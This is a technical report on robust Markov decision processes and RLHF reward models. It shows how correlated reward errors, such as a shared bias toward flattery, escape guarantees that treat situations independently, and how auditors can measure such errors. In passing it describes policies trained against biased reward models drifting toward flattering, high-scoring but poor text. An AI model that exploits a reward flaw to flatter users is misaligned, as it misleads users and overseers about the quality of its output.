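# Correlated reward model errors and the limits of per-situation robustness guarantees

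## Learned rewards, policies and what a robustness guarantee promises

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's actions or responses in place of the true reward, which nobody knows how to write down. Developers fit it to human judgements and then train a system to score well on it. Some of its errors affect only one situation, such as a wrong score on an unusual question about tax law. Others recur across situations. For example, if the people who supplied the judgements tended to favour flattery, the model may overrate flattery in every conversation. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical statement that the trained system will perform at least at a stated level despite such errors. Many of these guarantees treat the errors in each situation separately, and whether that causes harm depends on how the guarantee then combines the situations.

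### Decisions, policies and occupancy

The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In general it can depend on the whole history, but a stationary policy depends only on the current state and gives each action a probability $\pi(a|s)$. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

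There is a second way to write the return, and nearly everything about reward errors follows from it. Define the occupancy measure

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

which counts, with discounting, how often the policy visits each state and action. Move the expectation inside the sum over time, collect the terms that belong to the same state and action, and the return becomes

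$$\text{return} = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = d^\pi \cdot r .$$

The return is linear in the reward. A three-state example from Grand-Clément's (2026) lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates this. From a starting state, the agent moves to a good state or a bad one, then goes back to the start and repeats. The good state gives a reward of 1, and the other states give 0. If the policy reaches the good state with probability $q$ on each round, the occupancy of that state is $q(\gamma + \gamma^3 + \dots) = q\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $q = 1/2$, this is 2.37, which is also the return. If a reward model overestimates the good state's reward by 0.2, the predicted return is too high by 0.2 × 2.37, or 0.47.

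In general, write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $e = \hat r - r$ for the reward error, the model's score minus the true reward. Then

$$d^\pi \cdot \hat r - d^\pi \cdot r = d^\pi \cdot e .$$

Each error is weighted by how often the policy encounters it, and the weighted errors add up across situations. Errors with opposite signs therefore offset each other, while errors with the same sign accumulate.

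The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, because they multiply along a path. When the transitions are fixed, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope (a region with flat sides), and any point $d$ in it gives a policy $\pi(a|s) = d(s,a)/\sum_b d(s,b)$. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a point in that region.

### From human comparisons to a trained language model

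For a language model, the decision problem usually has a single step. The state is the prompt $x$, and the action is the whole response $y$. The occupancy measure is then the frequency of the prompt times the probability of the response, and the return is the average reward. In this report, "situation" means either a state of a decision process or a prompt.

People are poor at giving numerical rewards, since one rater's seven is another's five, so developers ask for comparisons instead. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The usual link between these choices and a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

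$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} .$$

When two responses differ in reward by 0.5, the better one is chosen about 62 percent of the time, and when they differ by 2, about 88 percent. The developer adjusts a neural network's parameters until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the fit. The network can therefore learn from the comparisons how much better one response is than another, but not how good either is in absolute terms, so it makes sense to treat the reward error as an error about the advantage of one action over another. One set of parameters produces the scores for all prompts. This makes the method useful, because the network can score responses no rater has seen, but it also spreads a bias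 in the comparisons to other prompts. If raters favoured the flattering response in a few thousand conversations, a network that adds a little to the score for flattery everywhere will fit their choices well. The reward error then includes a shared error, which is a part that moves together across many situations.

Training then proceeds by reinforcement learning. The language model produces responses to sampled prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the known policy from which training starts:

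$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one seldom gave. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is weighed against reward. The penalty has no term for the reward error.

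### The uncertainty set and the max-min objective

Robust methods start from the admission that $\hat r$ is only one candidate. In place of a single reward function they take an uncertainty set $\mathcal{R}$, the collection of reward functions that the guarantee must cover, and look for the policy whose worst return over that set is highest:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ d^\pi \cdot r .$$

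The robust policy is the one with the highest worst-case return over the reward functions in $\mathcal{R}$. The literature often describes the problem as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ that gives that policy the lowest return. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0. A policy that takes the first action with probability $x$ guarantees $\min\{x, 1-x\}$ per step, so the robust policy takes each action with probability $1/2$.

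Most of this theory was developed for uncertain transition probabilities with known rewards. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the transitions as known and the rewards as uncertain, which is the case that matters here. The paper mentions learning from human feedback or preferences as one setting where a precise reward function is hard to get. The set $\mathcal{R}$ might be a separate interval around each score, or a single limit on the error across all the scores together, and the choice has large consequences.

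### Rectangular sets and the worst-case recursion

An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product over states and actions, $\mathcal{R} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{R}_{s,a}$, so the reward of each action in each state varies independently within its own set. It is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only, $\mathcal{R} = \prod_s \mathcal{R}_s$. Rewards for different actions in the same state can then restrict each other, but rewards in different states cannot. Separate intervals around every score give an (s,a)-rectangular set. A separate error budget for each prompt, shared by the responses to that prompt, gives a set that is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. By Grand-Clément's test, a set is s-rectangular if using any one member in some states and any other in the rest always gives another member of the set. A set that fails this test is coupled.

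Economists had earlier introduced rectangularity to keep the updating of sets of beliefs consistent over time. In *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report published in a journal in 2005, Iyengar (2002) attached a set of transition probabilities to each state-action pair and proved that the main results of dynamic programming carry over to the robust problem under rectangularity. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) arrived at the same kind of model in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) named the looser, state-by-state version in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It is still in use, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) develop faster solvers for it in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*.

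The attraction is that one can find the worst case by working state by state. Fix a policy $\pi$ and a closed, bounded, s-rectangular set $\mathcal{R}$. For any list $v$ of guesses at the values of the states, define

$$(Tv)(s) = \min_{r_s \in \mathcal{R}_s} \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

Applying $T$ shrinks the distance between any two lists of guesses by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to a single list $u$ with $u = Tu$. This equation is the worst-case Bellman recursion. For any $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$, let $T_r$ be the same operation with that $r$ in place of the minimum. Then $u = Tu \le T_r u$. Repeatedly applying $T_r$ preserves the inequality, and the right-hand side converges to the value of $\pi$ under $r$, so $u$ is a lower bound for every reward function in the set. Because $\mathcal{R}$ is a product, the rewards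 that attain the minimum in each state together form a reward function $r^*$ in $\mathcal{R}$. The policy earns exactly $u$ under $r^*$, so the bound is tight.

When only the rewards are uncertain, linearity gives the same thing in one line:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{s}\sum_a d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a) = \sum_s \min_{r_s\in\mathcal{R}_s} \sum_a d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Finding a robust policy, rather than evaluating a given one, requires a maximum over action probabilities in front of the minimum in each state. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, this simplifies to assigning each action its lowest admissible reward and choosing the best action. With an s-rectangular set, the best choice may be a random mixture of actions, as in the coin toss above.

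The product structure was needed only at the last step, to combine the picks into one member of the set. Without it, $u$ is still a valid lower bound, but $\mathcal{R}$ may contain no reward function that attains it. Gadot and colleagues show that the recursion then computes the worst value over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{R}$, called its rectangular hull. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) shows that a closed, bounded and convex set of transition probabilities must be s-rectangular for the recursion to be exact for every choice of rewards, discount factor and start.

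The gap can be large. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two equally frequent one-step states. The policy's action has reward $1-t$ in the first and $2t-1$ in the second, where $t$ is the same unknown number between 0 and 1. The average reward is $t/2$, which is never below 0. A worst case taken state by state sets $t = 1$ in the first state and $t = 0$ in the second, giving an average of −0.5, which no single value of $t$ can produce. A rectangular worst case thus overstates the risk compared with a coupled one that has the same range in each state.

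Grand-Clément and colleagues describe an s-rectangular set as one where the adversary chooses "independently across different" states. Here "independently" means that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others. This is different from statistical independence, because it involves no probabilities. The adversary can therefore make every error bad at once, which independent random errors hardly ever do.

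### Three claims that go by the name of guarantee

Suppose first that the true reward $r(s,a)$ is known to be at least $\hat r(s,a) - \varepsilon(s,a)$ in every situation. Weighting these bounds by occupancy and summing them gives $d^\pi\cdot r \ge d^\pi\cdot\hat r - d^\pi\cdot\varepsilon$. This holds for any pattern of errors, shared or not, but it counts every error at its maximum, $\varepsilon(s,a)$.

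A bound on total return over a set instead guarantees that $d^\pi \cdot r \ge L$ for every $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$. It can be much tighter than the sum of the separate bounds for each situation, because a coupled set may rule out rewards that are at their worst in every situation at once. But it may provide only a weak guarantee for any one situation. For example, a single error budget for the whole problem limits the total loss but allows all of it to fall on one prompt.

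Finally, a bound may hold with a stated probability. Wiesemann and colleagues use past observations to build a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$ (their $\beta$ is an error rate, unrelated to the penalty weight above), then choose the policy with the best worst case over that region. Whenever the region contains the true parameters, the policy's true return is at least its worst return over the region, so this lower bound holds with confidence $1-\beta$ or more.

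The guarantee then depends on that claim, which can fail. Grand-Clément's version of the argument assumes that the observations come from the true process. If raters like flattery, their comparisons come from a reward that includes a bonus for it. Collecting more of these comparisons shrinks the confidence region around the wrong function, without lowering the stated probability that the region contains the true reward.

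Probabilistic guarantees also depend on whether errors are independent. If each of 100 situations has an interval that holds with probability 95 percent, and the errors are independent, then all 100 intervals hold at once with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent, which is useless as a joint guarantee. An analyst may sensibly bound the average error instead. Independent errors mostly cancel in an average, so assuming independence gives a narrow bound. If the errors are in fact shared, the narrow bound is unjustified, and the risk is larger than the analyst believes.

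### One hundred situations

In a small example, a system faces 100 equally frequent situations, each a single step long. In each it can take a safe action, whose reward is known to be 0, or a risky action, for which the reward model predicts 0.5. The reward error on the risky action in situation $i$, $e_i$, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the true gain from taking it is $0.5 - e_i$. The errors are jointly normal, with the same correlation $\rho$ between any two situations, and the example compares three values of $\rho$.

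The errors are independent when $\rho = 0$ and identical across all 100 situations when $\rho = 1$. When $\rho = 0.3$, each error is $e_i = \sqrt{0.3}\,c + \sqrt{0.7}\,u_i$, where $c$ is the same in every situation, the $u_i$ are independent of $c$ and of each other, and $c$ and the $u_i$ all have standard deviation 1. The shared component $c$ then accounts for 30 percent of the variance.

A policy that always takes the risky action has an occupancy of 1/100 on each of the 100 risky actions, so its true average gain is

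$$0.5 - \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_{100}}{100}.$$

The expected gain is 0.5 whatever the correlation. Each situation, considered on its own, has the same prediction and the same standard deviation in all three cases. The correlation affects only how far the average error can stray from zero.

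## Calculating how much risk the independence assumption hides

One formula gives the spread of the return error for any policy and any pattern of correlation. The return error is $d\cdot e$, where $d$ is the policy's occupancy measure and $e$ is the list of reward errors. Treat the errors as random with mean zero. The randomness expresses ignorance about where the reward model is wrong, since a trained model gives the same response the same score every time. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the errors, whose entry $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the expected product of errors $i$ and $j$. Squaring the weighted sum of errors and taking the expectation gives

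$$\mathrm{Var}(d\cdot e)=\sum_i\sum_j d_i\,d_j\,\mathbb{E}[e_i e_j]=d^\top\Sigma\, d .$$

The terms with $i=j$ contain only variances. The others contain covariances, which the independence assumption sets to zero. With 10,000 situations, the assumption keeps 10,000 terms and discards almost 100 million, so the discarded terms can dominate even when each is tiny.

Suppose the policy meets $n$ situations equally often, each error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. Every weight is then $1/n$, and the standard deviation of the average error is

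$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}+\rho}.$$

The first term under the root shrinks as $n$ grows, but the second does not, so averaging cannot bring the standard deviation below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. An analyst who assumes independence gets $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\rho=0.01$, this factor is about 10, so averaging over the 10,000 situations reduces error only as much as averaging over 99 independent ones would. Yet a correlation of 0.01 is easy to miss, because placing it two standard errors from zero takes about 40,000 independent pairs of observations.

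In the example of 100 situations, $\sigma$ is 1 and the expected gain from the risky action is 0.5, so the policy loses overall if the average error exceeds 0.5.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard deviation of the average error | Chance of an overall loss | Gain reached with 95 percent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | about 3 in 10 million | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.554 | 18 percent | −0.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 31 percent | −1.14 |

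With full correlation, the 100 situations carry the same risk as a single one. At $\rho=0.3$, increasing the number of situations from 100 to 10,000 raises the chance of a loss to only 18 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to yes-or-no failures. Take 1,000 situations, each with a 5 percent chance of a bad error. If the errors are independent, about 50 situations fail, with a standard deviation of 7, and the chance that 100 or more fail is less than one in a billion. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of errors raises the standard deviation to 23. If the errors are fully correlated, there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 situations fail and a 95 percent chance that none do. Each situation has the same 5 percent failure rate in all three cases, so an auditor who checks situations one at a time cannot tell the cases apart.

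### Which shared errors matter

A developer usually wants to know whether the trained policy is better than the reference policy. The relevant error is then $(d^\pi-d^{\text{ref}})\cdot e$, so the weights in the variance formula must be the differences in occupancy, some positive and some negative. If the reward model overrates everything by the same amount, both estimated returns rise equally and the error cancels, because total occupancy is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy. For a language model, an error that raises all scores on one prompt by a constant also cancels, even if the constant differs between prompts, because each prompt appears equally often under both policies. In a decision process with several steps, an error specific to one state generally remains, since policies differ in how often they reach that state.

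Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, use this difference and measure how much the constants contribute. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the preferred response's score had an average variance of 4.71 across the ten models, but the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores had an average variance of only 0.09. On chat prompts the figures were 4.22 and 2.37. If the errors on the two responses were independent and equally variable, the gap would have twice the variance of a single score. Assuming independence would overstate the variance of the gap on reasoning prompts roughly a hundredfold. The assumption can overstate or understate disagreement, depending on whether the shared part of the errors cancels.

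A bias towards flattery does not cancel when training makes the policy more flattering. Write the error as

$$e(x,y)=c(x)+b\,f(x,y)+u(x,y),$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt, $f$ is 1 for a flattering response and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the unknown amount by which the reward model overrates flattery, and the $u$ terms are independent. In the comparison with the reference policy, $c$ disappears and the $u$ terms mostly average out. What remains is $b$ times the change in the share of flattering responses. If that share rises from 20 to 60 percent and $b$ has standard deviation 1, the return error has a standard deviation of 0.4, whether there are a hundred prompts or a hundred million. If the share stays at 20 percent, the bias contributes nothing, however large $b$ is.

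Suppose there are 10,000 equally frequent prompts, each with one flattering and one plain response. If we replace the covariance matrix with a diagonal one that has the same variances, and ignore the small $u$ terms, the standard deviation is $0.4/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.004, a hundredth of the true figure. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, assume that the noise in the reward is independent across all prompt-response pairs, which makes $\Sigma$ diagonal. Under this assumption, they prove that a policy which moves less where the variance is high is no more likely to fall below the reference policy than one that ignores variance. *Risk-Aware Alignment* allows any covariance matrix and shows that, for small enough updates, weighting the policy's movement by the true $\Sigma$ gives the lowest chance of falling below the reference. But in the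 experiments, Banerjee and colleagues had "no estimate of the correlation between pairs" and went back to a diagonal matrix. By their theorem, if the true errors are correlated, the diagonal version can do no better than the full one and will usually do worse.

### The objection from expected value

Correlation does not change the expected return, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The risky action gains 0.5 on average in all three rows of the table, and an average of 50 of the 1,000 situations fail whether they fail separately or together. Someone who wants only the highest expected return could therefore argue that the correlations don't matter.

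The reply is correct within limits that Cameron, Hartford and colleagues (2021) identify in *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing*. They study the common procedure of predicting the average value of each unknown quantity and then optimising as if the predictions were exact. This is optimal when the objective is linear in the unknown quantities, even if they are correlated. When the objective multiplies them, the resulting decision can be worse than the best one by an unbounded factor, because $\mathbb{E}[AB]=\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[B]+\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$ and separate predictions of $A$ and $B$ leave out the covariance. In their example of choosing where to build facilities, the cost is demand times travel time, and both may rise together.

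With known transitions, the return is linear in the reward, so the reply holds for the expected return of a given policy. If the transitions are also uncertain, the return depends on the product of occupancy and reward, so its expectation includes their covariance. For example, a policy may visit a state far more often than expected in the same cases where the reward there is low.

A guarantee about bad outcomes is another matter. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, describe a criterion from Delage and Mannor (2010) that chooses the policy with the highest return reached with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the uncertain rewards are jointly normal, this return equals

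$$d\cdot\hat r - z_{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma\,d},$$

where $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. The last column of the table comes from this formula. Under independence, the criterion favours the risky action, with 0.34 against the safe action's 0. Once $\rho$ passes about 0.08, it favours the safe action, although the expected gain has not changed. The normal distribution also matters for computation. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard for general reward distributions, whereas the normal case reduces to a standard type of convex problem that solvers handle efficiently.

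Irreversible losses break the linearity in a different way. Suppose that an average loss worse than 0.5 destroys something no later gain can replace. The chance of this is practically zero when $\rho=0$, 3.6 percent when $\rho=0.3$ and 16 percent when $\rho=1$. Someone who maximises expected value and counts the full harm of the destruction therefore has to consider correlation. But a company that runs many small, unrelated systems and can add their gains and losses together may reasonably ignore the correlation within any one of them.

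The reply also depends on the errors still averaging zero after someone has used the scores to choose a policy, which they generally don't, because a high score is partly the result of a favourable error. Ruan and colleagues point to this optimistic bias in decisions based on small samples. Banerjee and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, the worst of which has the most uncertain score. In 39 percent of cases, a policy fitted to the noisy scores did worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15 percent for a policy that accounted for the variances.

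Correlation across situations makes the bias larger. Imagine ten candidate policies, none of them truly better than the reference. Each has picked up a different habit that the reward model may overrate, so the candidates' errors are independent of one another. The expected value of the largest of ten independent standard normal numbers is 1.54. If the errors within each candidate have the standard deviations in the table, the winner's predicted gain averages 0.15 under independence, 0.85 when $\rho=0.3$ and 1.54 when $\rho=1$. Its true gain is zero in every case. (An error that all ten candidates share would not affect which one wins.)

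A Bayesian developer can avoid this bias by choosing policies by a correct posterior mean, the expected gain given both the score and what was plausible beforehand, but computing it requires knowing the correlation. Suppose the developer's prior for a policy's gain is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the policy scores 0.5. Its posterior mean gain is 0.48 if the average error has the standard deviation for $\rho=0$, 0.22 for $\rho=0.3$ and 0.10 for $\rho=1$. The example of 100 situations skips this calculation by assuming that the expected gain is 0.5. In practice an analyst has to do the calculation, and one who assumes independence will trust the scores too much.

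### The correlation gap

When losses do not simply add up, correlation can raise the expected loss. In the example of 1,000 situations, suppose staff can repair up to 100 failures before those failures do harm. The expected number of unrepaired failures is less than one billionth under independence but 45 under full correlation, where there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 situations fail and 900 go unrepaired.

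Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, study this question in general. They start from a model that Scarf proposed in 1958, in which a decision maker knows the probability $p_i$ that each item $i$ will appear in a random set $S$, but not how the items depend on each other. The items might be customers who need a delivery, or situations in which a system fails. For a decision $x$ with cost $f(x,S)$, they define the correlation gap as

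$$\kappa=\frac{\text{expected cost under the worst joint distribution with these } p_i}{\text{expected cost if the items are independent}} .$$

For example, a teacher has $n$ students, each of whom comes to class with probability $1/n$, and the teacher must come, at a cost of 1, if any student does. If the students decide independently, the expected cost is $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches $1-1/e$, or about 0.63, as $n$ grows. If they take turns so that exactly one comes each day, each still comes with probability $1/n$, but the cost is always 1. The gap, measured as the ratio of the second cost to the first, approaches $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the gap never exceeds $e/(e-1)$ if the cost is submodular and does not fall as items are added. A cost is submodular if adding an item to a set never raises the cost by more than adding it to a smaller set inside that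 set would.

This bound gives limited reassurance about shared reward errors, because the teacher's worst case arises when the students avoid each other. If they all came together or all stayed at home, the expected cost would be only $1/n$. Shared errors make failures happen together, which is harmful when costs are supermodular, meaning that each further failure costs more than the last, as it does once the repair staff are fully occupied. For supermodular costs, Agrawal and colleagues construct the worst joint distribution by drawing one number uniformly between 0 and 1 and including every item whose $p_i$ exceeds it. If every $p_i$ is 5 percent, all the items fail together 5 percent of the time and none fail otherwise.

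The gap can then grow exponentially with the number of items. In one of their examples, each of $n$ customers requests one unit with probability 1/2. A planner can buy $n-1$ units of capacity in advance at a total cost of $n-1$, or $n$ units at a total cost of $n+2$. Each missing unit must be bought later for $2^n$. With 20 customers and independent requests, the planner should buy 19 units, for an expected total cost of 20. If instead either all the customers request a unit or none do, buying 19 units has an expected total cost of 524,307, while buying 20 costs 22.

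That last comparison is between two decisions, while the correlation gap holds the decision fixed. In *Price of Correlations in Stochastic Optimization*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2012) call the loss from ignoring correlations when choosing a decision the price of correlations. If the correlation gap is at most $\bar\kappa$ for every decision, then the decision that is best under independence has a worst-case expected cost at most $\bar\kappa$ times that of the best robust decision. Many practical problems have such a bound, though it may grow slowly with their size, as in placing facilities among $n$ cities, where it grows in proportion to $\log n$. Supermodular costs have no comparably small bound. Neither do subadditive costs, where covering two sets together costs no more than covering them separately, and the gap can grow almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. If losses add up, the gap is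 exactly 1, which is the objection from expected value in another form.

Checking pairs of situations for correlation may not be enough to rule out a joint failure. Ramachandra and Natarajan's *Submodularity, pairwise independence and correlation gap* gives an example with three events. Four outcomes are equally likely: only the first event happens, only the second, only the third, or all three. Any two of the events are independent, yet all three happen together a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would if fully independent. The variance formula is still correct because it uses only pairs, but deriving tail probabilities from it requires assuming a distribution, such as the joint normal in the table. If no two of the 1,000 situations are correlated, the chance of 100 or more failures is guaranteed only to be below about 1.9 percent, and the figure of one in a billion requires full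 independence.

### Parameter independence in Bayesian reinforcement learning

Bayesian reinforcement learning maintains a probability distribution over the decision processes an agent might be facing and updates it with data. A policy's value then has a distribution too, and its variance measures how uncertain the agent is about that value. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute this variance state by state, much as the Bellman recursion computes a value.

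They assume parameter independence: the unknown transition probabilities for each state-action pair are independent of those for every other pair. They also assume that no episode visits the same state twice, which one can arrange for tasks of fixed length by including the time step in the state. When the rewards are unknown as well, they further assume that rewards in different states are independent of each other and that rewards are independent of transitions. Under these conditions, the variance $U$ of a policy's value satisfies

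$$U(s)=\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,r(s,a)\Big]+\gamma^2 u(s)+\gamma^2\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a|s)\,\bar p(s'|s,a)\,U(s').$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average transition probability under the agent's beliefs, and $u(s)$ is a correction for uncertainty about the next step. The result is exact, whereas an earlier recursion gave only an upper bound. In a small example with known rewards, that bound was 21.3 and the true variance was 15.7.

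To see where independence comes in, let $A$ be the average reward in the current state and $B$ the average value of the next one. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A+\gamma B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(B)+2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the assumptions make the last term zero. If the reward model overrates flattery both now and later, the covariance is positive and the recursion leaves it out. Take a fixed sequence of ten states without discounting, where each reward has a standard deviation of 1. The recursion adds ten variances and gives the total a standard deviation of 3.2. With a correlation of 0.3 between rewards the true figure is 6.1, and with full correlation it is 10. The earlier recursion also gives 3.2 here once it includes the reward variances, so without independence it is no longer an upper bound.

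The independence assumption is natural in small problems where the agent keeps a separate record for every state and action. Luis and colleagues tested their method in such problems, including a grid of seven rooms where the agent can return to earlier states, which violates their condition on episodes. The method still lost less reward while learning than the methods they compared it with. But the agent held separate beliefs about each square's reward, whereas a reward network shares its parameters across all prompts.

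Restoring the missing covariances means giving up a purely local recursion, because the reward in one state may correlate with rewards many steps later. The calculation can still be cheap if the shared error has a simple form. Suppose that $e_i=b_i c+u_i$, where $c$ is a single shared component with variance 1, $b_i$ is its effect in situation $i$, and the $u_i$ are independent with variances $\tau_i^2$. Then

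$$d^\top\Sigma\,d=\Big(\sum_i d_i b_i\Big)^2+\sum_i d_i^2\tau_i^2,$$

which needs only one pass through the situations instead of a sum over all pairs. Another way is to sample complete reward functions from the agent's beliefs, compute the policy's return under each and take the variance of those returns. This includes whatever correlations the sampled functions contain. If every sampled function overrates flattery by the same amount, however, that error adds nothing to the variance, and the calculated risk is too low.

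## Measuring which reward errors are shared across situations

To find an error that all the sampled reward functions contain, an auditor needs a separate, trusted measure of quality, such as expert labels, unit tests for code or answer keys for mathematics. The auditor collects responses from many families of prompts, which are groups likely to produce similar errors, such as requests for essay feedback or questions about symptoms. The auditor then compares the reward model's scores with the trusted measure. The differences, called residuals, are estimates of the reward error. Part of this error may recur in every family, part may be confined to one family, and the rest is specific to single responses.

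### From scores to residuals

Comparison data leave the constant for each prompt undetermined, so the auditor should compare two responses to the same prompt and let the constant cancel. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$, the residual is

$$g = \big[\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)\big],$$

where $q$ is the trusted measure. Both gaps must be on the same scale. The Bradley–Terry formula converts expert choices to the reward model's scale: if experts prefer $y_1$ 73 percent of the time, the implied gap is 1.

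To measure an error tied to flattery, the auditor wants two responses that differ in flattery and little else. Ordinary pairs rarely meet this condition, because a flattering answer may also be longer or vaguer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) have a language model rewrite a response to add flattery, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because both carry traces of rewriting.

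Suppose an auditor makes such pairs for three prompts in each of four families, with $y_1$ as the flattering version.

| Family | Residuals | Family mean |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 1.0, 1.4, 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Essay feedback | 0.9, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Medical questions | 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Code review | 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 | 0.0 |

The overall mean is 0.6, so the reward model overrates flattery by 0.6 on average. The mean squared residual is 0.597, and it splits exactly:

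$$0.597 = 0.360 + 0.200 + 0.037 .$$

The square of the overall mean is 0.360, which is 60 percent of the total. The mean squared distance of the family means from the overall mean is 0.200, and the mean squared distance of single residuals from their family mean is 0.037. Most software for analysing variance subtracts the overall mean first, so an auditor who reports only the remaining variance omits the largest part of the error.

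Family means also differ by chance, since each is the average of only three residuals. After the usual correction for this, the estimated variance is 0.248 between families and 0.055 within them.

Detecting a correlation of 0.01 between errors takes about 40,000 independent pairs, but comparing scores with a trusted measure takes far less data. A shared component that produces this correlation has a standard deviation one tenth that of the whole error. If it shifts every residual (the difference between the score and the trusted measure) by that amount, about 400 independent residuals are enough to put their mean two standard errors from zero.

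### Clustered standard errors

The usual formula for a standard error treats the twelve residuals as independent and gives 0.15 for the mean of 0.6. But residuals from one family resemble each other, so twelve of them carry less information than the formula assumes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends an old correction from the social sciences for tests of language models whose questions come in groups, or clusters:

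$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}}=\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{naive}}+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\ \sum_{i<j}\delta_{ci}\,\delta_{cj}.$$

Here $\delta_{ci}$ is the amount by which result $i$ in cluster $c$ exceeds the mean of all $n$ results, and the inner sum counts each pair of results in a cluster once. The added term adds back the covariances between results in the same cluster. The formula still sets covariances between results in different clusters to zero, so it assumes that the clusters are independent.

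The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. To compare two models, Miller takes the difference between their results on each question and clusters those differences. An auditor can do the same with a new policy and the reference policy. *evalci* (2026) makes these decades-old methods easier to use by providing clustered and paired comparisons in a Python library.

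In the example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.23, which is still too small because the formula is accurate only with many clusters. Treating each family mean as one observation gives 0.26. With four families, the 95 percent interval for the overall error then runs from −0.2 to 1.4, so the auditor cannot yet rule out that the model has no general bias towards flattery. Adding a thousand prompts to each of the four families would reduce the standard error only to 0.25, while adding sixteen families with three prompts each would reduce it to about 0.12.

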